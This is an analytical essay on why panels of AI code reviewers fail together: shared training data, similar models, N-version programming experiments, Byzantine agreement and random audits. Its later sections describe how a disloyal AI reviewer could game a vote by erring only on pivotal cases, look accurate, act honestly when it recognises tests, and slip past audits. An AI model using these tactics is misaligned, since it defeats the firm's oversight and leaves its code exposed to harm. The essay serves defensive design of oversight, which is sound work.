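Training data is a second source of shared errors. Models from different companies learn from much the same public text, so they can pick up the same misconceptions. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. On the items that all nine got wrong, about half of the errors were answers of "contradiction" where people saw none. Common training data would explain this tendency, but Kohli didn't test that explanation.

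Developers also train models to earn high scores from human raters or other models, and every model trained on the same scoring picks up its quirks. *RoPoLL* (2026) offers indirect evidence of this. The average correlation between pairs of its 13 AI judges was 0.49 on two datasets labelled by humans and 0.71 on one labelled by GPT-4. The paper attributes the higher figure to the judges having learned from similar scoring guidelines. The datasets also contain different questions, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

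Agents share the most when they have the same base model. Littlewood and colleagues point out that copying a component copies its design faults. A vote among five copies of one model with one prompt can remove errors that vary from run to run, but not errors that every copy makes. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) concludes from this that a model that is less accurate in a single run can overtake a better one after voting, and reports such a reversal in its experiments. For example, five copies of a reviewer with 12% random error would get about 14 of the 1,000 decisions wrong after voting, while five copies of one that always fails on the same 10% would get 100 wrong.

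Errors can coincide even when the faults behind them are unrelated. Bishop describes two different faults in a flight-sensor program, both in the part that detects broken sensors. Each tended to cause failures when a sensor's status changed, so two versions with different faults failed in the same bursts. Similarly, reviewers with unrelated gaps in their knowledge of encryption would make errors together on pull requests that change the encryption code.

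### Finding and repairing a shared error

A bias doesn't react to checks. If the five reviewers trust misleading descriptions, they will do so in a test as readily as in ordinary use, and they won't become more careful when the firm starts looking for the problem. An agent with an aim might do exactly that, or might move its errors to where nobody is looking. (An attacker who learns of the bias can still exploit it.)

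Testing can therefore find a systematic failure, given enough cases. A shared error that affects one pull request in ten has a 99% chance of showing up in 44 randomly chosen tests. Rarer errors take more tests to find. According to figures from Littlewood and colleagues, a tester who wants to be 99% confident that a system fails on fewer than one case in 1,000 has to see about 4,600 cases in a row without a failure. The test cases also have to resemble the ones the system will handle in use.

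The reviewers' verdicts must be checked against right answers from outside the panel, because comparing the verdicts with each other exposes errors that only some reviewers make but misses any that all five make. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, warn that repairs based on such comparisons may make each software version more reliable but also make the versions more alike.

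A firm can't avoid this work by calculating the panel's error rate from its members' error rates. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) considers three programs that run once a second and vote, each failing once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, the chance that the system fails within an hour is about one in 100 million. If the dependence between failures is unknown, the chance could be anything from zero to about one in 100.

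The repair may take little work, because one correction to a shared prompt or base model reaches every copy. In the panel with 100 wrong decisions, a single fix could in principle remove all 100 errors, which changing the number of voters could not do. Popov and Littlewood show that if testers recognise every failure they trigger and every fix works perfectly, no case becomes harder. But a new instruction to a language model may correct the verdicts on misleading descriptions and turn other, correct verdicts into wrong ones, so the firm has to rerun the old tests after each change.

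### How much agreement is worth

Suppose all five reviewers return the same verdict on a pull request. If t, each reviewer's chance of error, is 0.1 on every pull request, the chance that they are all wrong is about one in 59,000. If t is 0.6 on 100 pull requests and 0.044 on the other 900, the chance is about one in 93. If the reviewers all fail on the same 100, they always agree, and a unanimous verdict is wrong one time in ten, as often as a single reviewer's.

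Kohli's panel of nine models is a real example. Each model was right about 68% of the time, and if they had erred independently, a unanimous verdict would have been right 99.99% of the time. They were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items, but right on only 90.9% of those. Some of the errors are debatable, because the right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree. But it is hard to explain by that alone why about one unanimous verdict in 11 was wrong, rather than one in 10,000.

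Agreement between runs of a single model can be worth even less. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on 198 difficult science questions, and majority voting backfired on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. For the weaker model, which was close to guessing, higher agreement between runs wasn't associated with higher accuracy. Stronger models would get more of these questions right, so we can infer little about them from these percentages. But on any question a model usually gets wrong, its runs will tend to agree on a wrong answer if they agree at all.

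This matters for a common safeguard, in which people check only the cases where the agents disagree. Suppose the firm sends every split vote to an engineer who is always right. In the panel where t is 0.1 for every pull request, the engineer would see about 410 of the 1,000, and almost no errors would get through. In the panel where t is 0.6 for 100 hard pull requests, the engineer would see about 274, and about 8 errors would get through. If all five reviewers fail on the same 100 pull requests, there would be no split votes, so the engineer would see none of the pull requests and all 100 errors would get through.

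## How far diversity makes agents fail independently

The obvious remedy for shared errors is to make the reviewers different. The firm could buy them from five companies, build them on five models and give them five sets of instructions, in the hope that they will fail independently. Engineers first tried this with N-version programming, a method dating from 1978 in which separately written programs vote on each output. Cost was a major obstacle, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), since N versions cost about N times as much as one. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and researchers have now repeated the method's best-known experiment using AI programmers.

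### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

The 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, by Knight and Leveson, reports the original experiment. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be admitted to the experiment, and then ran on a million more. A program counted as failing a test if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a carefully tested reference program.

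Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on about 126 inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

The common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both universities, so shared teaching doesn't explain them. Many of the faults were small mistakes about geometry. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Experience didn't prevent such mistakes either, since the most experienced real-time programmer in the group wrote a program with several of the shared faults.

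Programs with the same fault don't always fail on the same inputs, though. Four students' programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. This fault made each program fail between 71 and 206 times, but there were only eight inputs on which it made more than one of them fail.

Knight and Leveson rejected independence for the problem they had tested, and advised against relying on N-version programming where lives are at stake until there was more evidence. They didn't conclude that voting is useless, and their counts suggest that it would have helped a lot. The average program failed on 702 of the million inputs. The number of programs that failed together on each input implies that, in a panel of three programs picked at random, a majority would have failed on about 37 inputs, compared with about 1 if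 failures were independent. Anyone who assumed independence would have greatly overestimated the panel's reliability, but the panel would still have failed 19 times less often than a single program.

### The same experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to AI coding agents. They combined five coding tools, such as Claude Code and Cursor, with 23 models, and asked for a program in each of three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 admission tests. The table compares the two experiments, with all failures counted over a million inputs. The three-program figures for 1986 and both figures for independent votes are calculated from the published counts.

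| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs admitted | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 126 | 115 |
| Average failures of one program | 702 | 387 |
| Average failures of a three-program vote | about 37 | 131 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |

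Failures are again not independent, but voting still helps. The gain is about threefold, much smaller than the 19-fold gain in 1986, even though coincident failures were closer to the number predicted under independence (3.7 times that number, compared with ten times in 1986). The size of this excess is therefore a poor guide to how much voting helps.

The gain came from the trios that never failed. The 48 programs can form 17,296 different trios, and 11,844 of them had no failures. The other 5,452 failed about 416 times each on average, slightly more than the average single program.

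One group of programs makes the 416 so high. The published figures are consistent with 18 programs that all fail on the same 419 inputs. A trio fails on all 419 if it contains at least two of these programs, and 5,406 trios do. The other 46 failing trios are consistent with a pair of programs that share about ten other failures.

The shared fault accounts for about 157 of the average program's 387 failures. Nearly all of the other 230 were unique to one program, and most of those came from a very bad program that failed 10,469 times. Voting removed almost all of the 230, as it would with independent errors, but cut the 157 only to 131. It also limited the worst case, since no trio failed more than 419 times.

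The main fault was again a geometric mistake. Two of the fifteen launch conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of the agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle can contain them. Ron and colleagues blame weaknesses in the specification for many of the shared failures. This one seems to have happened more because the question was hard than because it was unclear, so a better specification might not have prevented it.

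Using different coding tools and languages didn't prevent programs from failing on the same inputs. Among pairs of failing programs from the same tool, 34 of 52 (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 87 of 158 (55%) among pairs from different tools.

A larger panel would have done somewhat better, because fewer than half of the programs (18 of 48) had the shared fault. A panel of five would have failed on about 111 inputs on average, and in a panel of all 48, the 30 programs without the fault would have outvoted the rest. If 30 programs had shared the fault instead, larger panels would have failed more often, as Eckhardt and Lee's model of difficulty implies.

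No panel could beat the best single program, because 27 programs never failed, including all 11 from OpenAI's Codex. But a buyer couldn't easily have picked them out, because the admission test did little to separate them from the faulty programs. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests.

The exact figures are not very reliable, because the experiment covers a single problem and each combination of tool, model and language produced only one program. If the circle fault had appeared in 10 of the 48 programs instead of 18, voting would have looked far better.

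### How much of the possible gain a vote captures

In a much broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), twelve models wrote programs for 224 programming-contest problems, in five languages and with three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then formed panels of three and five programs that voted on every remaining test.

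Their most useful measure compares the gain from voting with the gain that independence would have allowed:

(reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) / (reliability if failures were independent − average reliability of its members).

The measure is 0 if voting does not improve reliability and 1 if it improves it as much as it would with independent failures. Panels of three programs scored 0.43 and panels of five scored 0.44. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. With independent failures, it would have been about 0.95 for five.

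The benefit of diversity depended heavily on its source. Panels of five drawn from a single model captured only 0.24 of the possible gain, while panels with at least two models captured 0.44. Mixing programming languages helped less (0.44, against 0.37 without mixing), and mixing prompts hardly helped at all (0.44 against 0.42). A firm that gives five copies of one model different instructions therefore probably gains very little diversity.

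One code reviewer gets 100 of the 1,000 decisions wrong, and five independent reviewers voting would get 9 wrong, so voting could prevent at most 91 errors. If the five reviewers behaved like these panels, a mixed panel would achieve 0.44 of that reduction and get about 60 wrong, while a panel built on one model would achieve 0.24 and get about 78 wrong. Both figures are far above 9, though they are only rough estimates because reviewing code isn't the same as writing it.

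The baseline in this study treats all tests for a problem as equally hard, so part of the measured correlation must come from some tests being harder than others, the mechanism Eckhardt and Lee described. Nogueira and colleagues reduced this effect by analysing ordinary and extreme inputs separately, and found that the programs failed together even more on the extreme ones. A firm that only wants to know how well a vote will work does not need to know whether failures coincide because some cases are hard or because the models are similar.

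Programs can also look more diverse than they are. The researchers read about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same flaw. They used overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how the values were arranged on it. A different set of tests might have made many more of those programs fail together.

No panel beat the best single model. The most reliable pairing, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, had a reliability of 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone had 0.98. The study left out the largest frontier models, so its reliability figures are probably too low for current systems. It is harder to say whether its correlations are also too low.

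### Do better models fail more alike?

Different language models often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. On the first, where each question has three wrong options, two models that both got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked at random. On the second, which has more options, they agreed 42% of the time, against about 13% at random.

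This matters most for votes with more than two options. In those votes, a panel whose members are often wrong can still do well if their wrong answers are spread across the options. Here the wrong answers cluster, so one of them can win more easily. A yes/no vote has only one wrong answer, so two reviewers that are both wrong always agree.

Models agreed on more of their errors if they came from the same company, had the same architecture or were more accurate. According to the regression on the first leaderboard, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both get wrong. If both are one standard deviation more accurate, the figure is about 74%. A few mistakes in the answer key could contribute to this increase, because two models that both give the correct answer would then count as making the same error, and more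 accurate models would do so more often.

Models from different companies also don't always fail independently. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. It starts from how often two models agree and subtracts the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

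(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two reviewers with 10% error would agree on 82% of yes/no decisions if their errors were independent, because both would be right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time. The two reviewers that are both wrong on 38 of the 1,000 pull requests agree on 87.6%, which gives a score of 0.31. The full measure also uses the probabilities that models assign to each answer. Among 130 models sorted into five groups by accuracy, models in the more accurate groups were more similar to models from other developers in the same group. Harder questions explained little of this trend.

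Nogueira and colleagues report the opposite for code, where stronger models' failures were less similar to those of other models. The tasks differ, but the measurements may also explain part of the conflict. Goel and colleagues compare models of similar accuracy, whereas the code study also compares strong models with weak ones, and its similarity score tends to be low for such pairs. For example, if two programs both fail the same one of a problem's ten tests and pass the rest, they score 3. If one program fails only that test and the other fails it and four more, they score only 1, even though they still share the stronger program's only failure. It is therefore unclear whether a panel of the strongest current models would be more or less diverse than a panel of weaker ones.

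### AI judges and similar models

Similarity is a particular problem when one AI system checks another's work. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether 39 models had answered questions correctly, without showing the judges the right answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers as correct for Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% for Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right less often than Llama-3.1-70B, scoring 41% against 51%.

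All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy, so the bias was not just a preference for their own model family. The remaining correlation between similarity and score ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. Kim and colleagues say the likely reason is that a judge whose own answer is wrong will mark the same answer correct when another model gives it. In their data, judges consistently overrated models less accurate than themselves.

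For the firm, this means that it matters how similar the reviewers are to the coding agent, as well as to each other. A coding agent that misunderstands a security rule will write code that breaks the rule, and a reviewer with the same misunderstanding will approve it. Five reviewers with different blind spots could still be a weak check if each shares a different part of the coding agent's blind spots.

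Correlated judgements can also matter between organisations. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms hiring for the same kind of job, each interviewing its top quarter of applicants. If every firm ranked the applicants at random, only about 0.3% would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Many of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the 20% is not an error rate. But a good applicant whom one firm's model underrates is much less likely to get an interview at one of the other 19 than if the firms judged independently.

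### Forecasts and legal questions

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The formula for the effective number of judges makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, although Spiro gives 1.3.

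That correlation overstates how much the models share mistakes. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If two perfect forecasters each give every toss of a fair coin a 50% chance of heads, their errors are always identical and the correlation is 1, even though neither has made a mistake. Some of the 0.77 must come from events that nobody could have predicted with certainty.

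The direction of the errors is better evidence of a shared fault. All three models overestimated the probability of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, so averaging their forecasts doesn't remove the bias. Human forecasters on the same platform were much more accurate. But before ChatGPT's release, their errors followed a similar pattern across topics to the models' errors, which suggests that the models may have learned some of their biases from people. This evidence is weak because the comparison covers only five topics. If the models did learn biases from people, a human reviewer's errors won't be fully independent of a model's.

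*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on questions that included 305 multiple-choice items. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% of these right, and the worst got 57.7%.

Gaps this wide can make a vote less accurate than its best member even if the errors are independent, because an equal vote gives the weakest model as much influence as the strongest. In the earlier panel of three, reviewer A erred on 2% of cases and reviewers B and C on 20% each. If their errors had been independent, the majority would still have got about 46 of 1,000 decisions wrong, compared with 20 for A alone. A firm with good evidence about which reviewer is best should compare any panel with that reviewer before paying for the others.

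### What partial diversity is worth

The same question arises for layered safety measures. Developers who can't fully trust any one protection often stack several, so that one can catch what another misses. Leonard Dung and Florian Mai argue in their 2025 paper *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that this helps only to the extent that the protections' failures are uncorrelated. If they all failed under the same conditions, adding more would give no extra safety.

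Suppose that a harmful change has to get past two reviewers, each of which misses 100 out of 1,000 such changes. The number that both miss depends on the correlation between their errors:

| Correlation | Harmful changes that both reviewers miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.31 | 38 |
| 0.77 | 79 |
| 1 | 100 |

A second reviewer whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 with the first's still stops about a fifth of what the first missed. Whether this justifies the cost depends on how much harm the changes would do. It probably doesn't for a typing error in a help page, but it may well for a flaw that exposes customers' passwords, provided that the firm plans for 79 misses rather than the 10 it would expect if the reviewers' errors were independent.

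Every experiment here on code supports the critics of diversity, who say that separate development doesn't produce independent failures. Any safety claim that multiplies error rates together is therefore unjustified without a direct test of independence. But supporters are right that a vote can be useful even when failures aren't independent. It can remove one-off failures and protect against an unusually bad member, and this helps most when nobody can tell in advance which member is bad. In the experiment with coding agents, however, about two-fifths of the average program's failures came from one shared fault, and voting barely reduced them.

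The firm is likely to gain more from diversity if it chooses reviewers whose measured errors overlap least. In the contest problems, the pair of models with the least similar failures, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, captured 0.59 of the possible gain in panels of three and 0.69 in panels of five, compared with an average of about 0.44. Knight and Leveson recommended something similar for software. They noted that hardware designers look for common ways of failing and change the design to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make components fail differently. To do the same, the firm would collect the pull requests on which several reviewers fail and find a reviewer or an automatic test that handles them.

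Choosing in this way takes a lot of data, because coincident failures are much rarer than single ones. If two reviewers are both wrong on 38 of 1,000 test cases, chance could easily have moved that count by six in either direction. A thousand cases are enough to distinguish this pair from an independent one, which would be wrong together on about 10, but not from a pair that is wrong together on 30. A firm that tries many pairs and keeps the one with the lowest count will tend to pick a pair whose count was low partly by chance.

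## Adversarial failure: errors placed where they do the most harm

A firm that picks reviewers by how often they have failed together assumes that this pattern will continue. That is a reasonable assumption when chance or a shared bias causes the errors, but a poor one when an agent or an attacker chooses where to place them.

### The worst arrangement of 500 errors

Suppose an adversary can choose which 500 of the five reviewers' 5,000 judgements are wrong. Three wrong votes are enough to make a decision wrong, and a fourth adds nothing, so the adversary does the most damage by placing the errors in groups of three. This makes 166 of the 1,000 decisions wrong, compared with 100 for a lone reviewer and about 9 for five reviewers whose errors are independent. If no pull request received more than two of the errors, the vote would get every decision right.

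No arrangement does more damage than groups of three. Bax (2021), in *Selecting a number of voters for a voting ensemble*, proves that if an odd number m of voters have an average error rate p below one half, their majority is wrong in at most

2p × (1 − 1/(m + 1))

of all cases. With p at 10%, the limit is 15% for three voters and 16.7% for five. It approaches 20% as the panel grows, because a bare majority is a smaller share of a large panel than of a small one, so each wrong decision uses up a smaller share of the errors.

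*How many classifiers do we need?* (2024) describes a condition, called competence, under which a majority vote is always more accurate than its average member. Roughly, close votes must be right at least as often as they are wrong. An adversary who groups the errors in threes breaks this condition, because all 166 of the resulting three-to-two votes are wrong.

The firm could remove the benefit of grouping errors by picking one of the five verdicts at random for each pull request instead of counting votes. It could then expect 100 wrong decisions however the adversary arranged the 500 errors. But it would lose the protection that voting offers against accidental errors, so this is only worth doing if the firm fears that most of the votes on a pull request may be wrong together.

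The number of wrong decisions also understates the harm, because an adversary picks which decisions to spoil. Say 20 of the 1,000 pull requests affect customers' passwords. Spoiling all 20 takes 60 wrong judgements, an error rate of 1.2%. Reviewers who erred independently at that rate would get about 17 in every million decisions wrong.

### Disloyal reviewers on a panel of five

An adversary is more likely to control particular reviewers than a fixed number of errors. A reviewer is disloyal if it votes to serve some aim other than the firm's. In the table, disloyal reviewers always vote wrong, and loyal ones err independently 10% of the time. The last column shows what happens if the firm follows one randomly chosen verdict.

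| Disloyal reviewers | Loyal errors that make the majority wrong | Wrong decisions in 1,000, majority vote | Wrong decisions in 1,000, random verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 5 | 9 | 100 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | 52 | 280 |
| 2 | 1 of 3 | 271 | 460 |
| 3 | none | 1,000 | 640 |

One disloyal reviewer raises the panel's error rate sixfold to 5.2%, which is still about half the rate of a single loyal reviewer. With two, the panel errs whenever any of the three loyal reviewers does, which happens 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). Three disloyal reviewers are a majority, so they decide the outcome however the loyal reviewers vote.

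A disloyal reviewer's vote changes the outcome only when exactly two of the other four reviewers are wrong, which happens on about 49 of the 1,000 pull requests. If it could see the other votes first, it could vote wrongly on only those 49, and the panel would still get 52 decisions wrong, as many as if it always voted wrongly. A reviewer that was always wrong would be easy to spot. This one would have an error rate of 4.9%, half that of the loyal reviewers, so a firm that ranked reviewers by accuracy would put it at the top.

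This is a good reason to keep every vote sealed until all five are in. If a disloyal reviewer cast the same 49 wrong votes at random, the panel would make about 6 wrong decisions, fewer than if that reviewer were loyal and erred 10% of the time. A disloyal reviewer might still guess which cases its colleagues find hard, so sealing the votes probably won't remove all of its advantage.

The firm can also enlarge the panel. With two disloyal reviewers, a panel of seven would get 81 decisions wrong, a panel of nine would get 26 wrong, and a panel of eleven would get 8 wrong, which is about as good as a panel of five loyal reviewers. These figures assume that the number of disloyal reviewers stays at two, which is doubtful if the new reviewers run on the same model as the disloyal ones.

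### The Byzantine generals problem

So far, a trusted program has counted the votes, and each reviewer has cast a single vote. When agents coordinate without such a program, a disloyal one can also tell different colleagues different things. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, worked out how many loyal members a group needs in that situation. In their story, several generals have surrounded a city and can communicate only by messenger. They must agree on a plan, but some of them may be traitors.

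Lamport and colleagues reduce this to a simpler task, in which a commander sends an order to his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, that order must be the one he sent.

Three generals can't guarantee that the loyal ones will act together if one of the three is a traitor. Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives the order "attack", and Lieutenant 2 tells him that the commander said "retreat". If Lieutenant 2 is lying, the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 must attack. But the commander may instead be a traitor who gave the two lieutenants different orders. Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases, so he has to attack in both. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 has to retreat whenever the commander tells him to. A traitorous commander can therefore make two loyal lieutenants do opposite things. Lamport and colleagues warn that informal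 arguments about such problems often go wrong, and refer to their earlier paper for the rigorous proof.

The result for larger groups follows from this one. Suppose some method allowed 3f generals to cope with f traitors. Three generals could then use it by each playing the parts of f generals. A traitor among the three would control only f parts, which the method can handle, so three generals could cope with one traitor, which is impossible. Coping with f traitors therefore takes at least 3f + 1 generals.

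Four generals can reach agreement even if one of them is a traitor. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each of them tells the other two what he heard, and each follows the majority of the three versions he now has. If one lieutenant lies, the two loyal ones still have two true versions each, so they follow the commander's order. If the commander is the traitor, the three lieutenants are all loyal and end up with the same three versions, so they all do the same thing. The method extends to more traitors, but the number of messages grows quickly. With two traitors among seven generals, the last round alone takes 120 messages.

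Requiring only approximate agreement doesn't make the problem easier. Lamport and colleagues show that three generals can't cope with one traitor among them even if they only have to attack within ten minutes of one another.

Signatures that nobody can forge make agreement easier. If a traitorous commander signs one order to attack and another to retreat, the lieutenants can show each other the orders and see that he is the traitor. They can then both apply a rule fixed in advance, such as retreating when orders conflict. With signatures, the loyal generals can agree however many traitors there are. They may still agree on a bad plan, since traitors can win a vote if they are most of the voters.

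A trusted vote-counter makes this exchange of messages unnecessary, because every vote reaches the counter once and nobody acts on a private version. The loyal members then only have to outnumber the f disloyal ones, which takes f + 1 loyal members and 2f + 1 in total. Five agents can therefore tolerate two traitors with a trusted counter, but only one with neither a counter nor signatures. Schneider's *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* covers both Byzantine failures and fail-stop failures, in which a component halts instead of giving wrong answers. One surviving component is enough in the fail-stop case, so f + 1 components can tolerate f failures.

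These numbers apply only if loyal members make no mistakes. Lamport and colleagues note that a few traitors can swing a vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly split, and then neither plan could be called bad. But in code review, a pull request with a security hole is bad even if the loyal reviewers are split over it. Five reviewers with two traitors therefore satisfy 2f + 1 but still get 27% of their decisions wrong.

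### Safety engineering or security

LessWrong users have disputed how far this kind of engineering applies to AI. In *Godzilla Strategies*, Wentworth (2022) argues that using one AI to oversee another is like asking Godzilla to stop a bigger Godzilla. He says such plans are brittle because people use an AI overseer when they can't notice the problems themselves, so they can't recover if the overseer fails.

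Several engineers objected in the comments that reliable systems are often made from unreliable parts. Computers correct errors in their own memory, data centres keep working while disks fail, and safety-critical systems run several processors and compare the results. One engineer calculated that if a system fails only when an AI and its overseer both fail, its failure rate is the product of theirs, so two 10% failure rates give 1%. He acknowledged that the two failures could be related, but said they don't have to be.

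A comment on *Godzilla Strategies* replies that this multiplication works because hardware faults are mostly random and independent. Its main example is the checksum, a short number that a computer calculates from data by a public rule and stores or sends with it. If noise alters the data, the checksum will almost certainly no longer match; a 32-bit checksum misses random damage about once in four billion times. But a person who alters the data on purpose can recalculate the checksum, so it offers no protection against deliberate changes. That protection requires a digital signature, which nobody can produce without a secret key. The comment concludes that failures which aren't random and independent are security problems, and that advanced AI systems would fail by steering events, not by accident. People would then see failures that the multiplied probabilities had seemed to rule out.

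Lamport and colleagues made the same distinction in 1982, in discussing how computers might sign messages. To guard against random malfunction, they suggested turning each message into a whole number M, multiplying it by a secret odd number K, and keeping the remainder after division by P, a large power of two. A faulty computer that doesn't have K has only a 1 in P chance of producing the right signature. But if M is odd, anybody who sees one signed message can calculate K from it, so for what they call malicious intelligence, they referred the reader to cryptography.

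The comment is right about checksums, but it puts the boundary in the wrong place. Security methods become necessary when the errors depend on the checks, because only then does a better check lead to different errors. Disks from one batch tend to fail together, as the comment points out, and people allow for this with extra margin. Those failures aren't independent, but planning for them is ordinary safety engineering, as is searching for errors that five reviewers share. Contradictory messages can also arise without an adversary. In *The Intertwining of Safety and Security*, a mailing-list exchange between safety engineers, Driscoll (2016) reports seeing three-way Byzantine failures several times a minute. In the same exchange, Chris Johnson names coordinated attacks on independent components as one thing that distinguishes security from safety.

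People also disagree about whether AI agents call for these methods. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* holds that AI safety and computer security need much the same way of thinking, though a security engineer faces adversaries who already exist and an AI designer tries not to create one. In the forum thread *I believe the security mindset is inappropriate for AI*, one participant objects that the comparison fails because conventional programs are rigid and AI systems aren't. Another answers that people have found simple strategies that beat superhuman Go programs, and inputs that fool image-recognition systems. These examples show that a system can perform very well on average and still fail badly against an opponent who looks for its gaps, although, as the thread also notes, they don't show that the systems have aims of their own.

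### What a tested error rate leaves out

*Programming Satan's Computer*, by Anderson and Needham, contrasts Murphy's computer, which goes wrong by accident, with Satan's, which gives answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". The paper is about computer networks under an opponent's control and the exchanges computers use to prove their identity to each other. These exchanges often have only two to five messages, and experts had published and studied them, yet one serious flaw went unnoticed for 12 years and another for 17. Anderson and Needham remark that designers can always check for familiar mistakes, but that people occasionally find new ones.

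Testing predicts accidents because the test cases are a fair sample of later cases, and the system treats both alike. An adversary can undermine both assumptions. Suppose a disloyal reviewer votes honestly on everything except changes to the payment system. If the test set contains no such changes, the reviewer will pass however many tests the firm runs. Adding payment changes to the tests helps only if the reviewer can't distinguish them from real ones. Otherwise, it can vote honestly whenever it recognises a test, and the results won't predict its votes on real payment changes.

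The error rate can also be misleading. A reviewer that approves one disastrous change in 10,000 has an error rate of 0.01%, so it would look much safer than an honest reviewer that makes small mistakes in 10% of cases. The firm can estimate the harm from accidents by multiplying the error rate by the average harm of an error, but for adversarial failures it has to consider the worst single act the agent has the opportunity to commit.

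### What random audits catch

Audits of real work avoid part of this problem. If a trusted engineer checks a random tenth of all acts, and nobody can predict which, an agent gains nothing from recognising tests. The chance that k bad acts all escape the audit is 0.9ᵏ, which is about 12% for 20 bad acts but 90% for a single one.

Random audits are therefore a good defence against an agent that does many small harms, since it gets away with only nine on average before an audit catches it. They are much less use against a single decisive act, because the firm would have to audit 90% of all acts to have a 90% chance of catching it. These figures assume that the engineer recognises every bad act audited. If the engineer misses half of them, an agent that commits 20 bad acts has a 36% chance of escaping detection.

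The threat of an audit may deter some agents. Suppose an agent gains G from a bad act that goes unnoticed and loses L if caught. If the firm audits 10% of acts, the agent gains on average when L is less than nine times G. A firm can usually make L high enough when G is small, but not when the act is so large that the agent wouldn't care about any later penalty.

The firm does better if it focuses its audits on the pull requests that could do the most harm. Suppose it can audit 100 of every 1,000 pull requests, and 20 of the 1,000 affect passwords. It could check all 20 and spend the remaining 80 audits at random on the other 980. A single bad approval among the 20 would then be certain to be audited, but the chance that 20 small harms among the other 980 all escape audit would rise from 12% to about 18%. That is a good trade, as long as the firm has correctly identified the dangerous pull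 requests. It also needs to complete those audits before merging the changes, since a later audit would find the damage but not prevent it.

### An attacker outside the organisation

An organisation can suffer adversarial failure even if all its members are loyal. Suppose the five reviewers share a bias, and an outsider who knows about it submits pull requests that trigger it. From the inside this looks like systematic failure, because no reviewer has a harmful aim. But the outsider chooses where the errors occur, so the firm can no longer use the average error rate to predict what will happen.

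The earlier panel of five got 69 of the 1,000 decisions wrong, nearly all of them among 100 hard pull requests. If an attacker submits only hard pull requests, the panel will decide wrongly 68% of the time, and adding reviewers makes this worse. The firm's error rate under attack therefore depends on the most difficult case the attacker can find, rather than on the average difficulty of cases, as it does in ordinary use.

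Very rare biases become dangerous when an attacker can exploit them. Suppose all five reviewers approve any change with a certain feature, which turns up by accident in one of every 100,000 pull requests. Testing them on 4,600 random pull requests would miss the feature about 95% of the time. The feature would hardly matter if it only appeared by accident, but an attacker who knew of it could include it in every submission.

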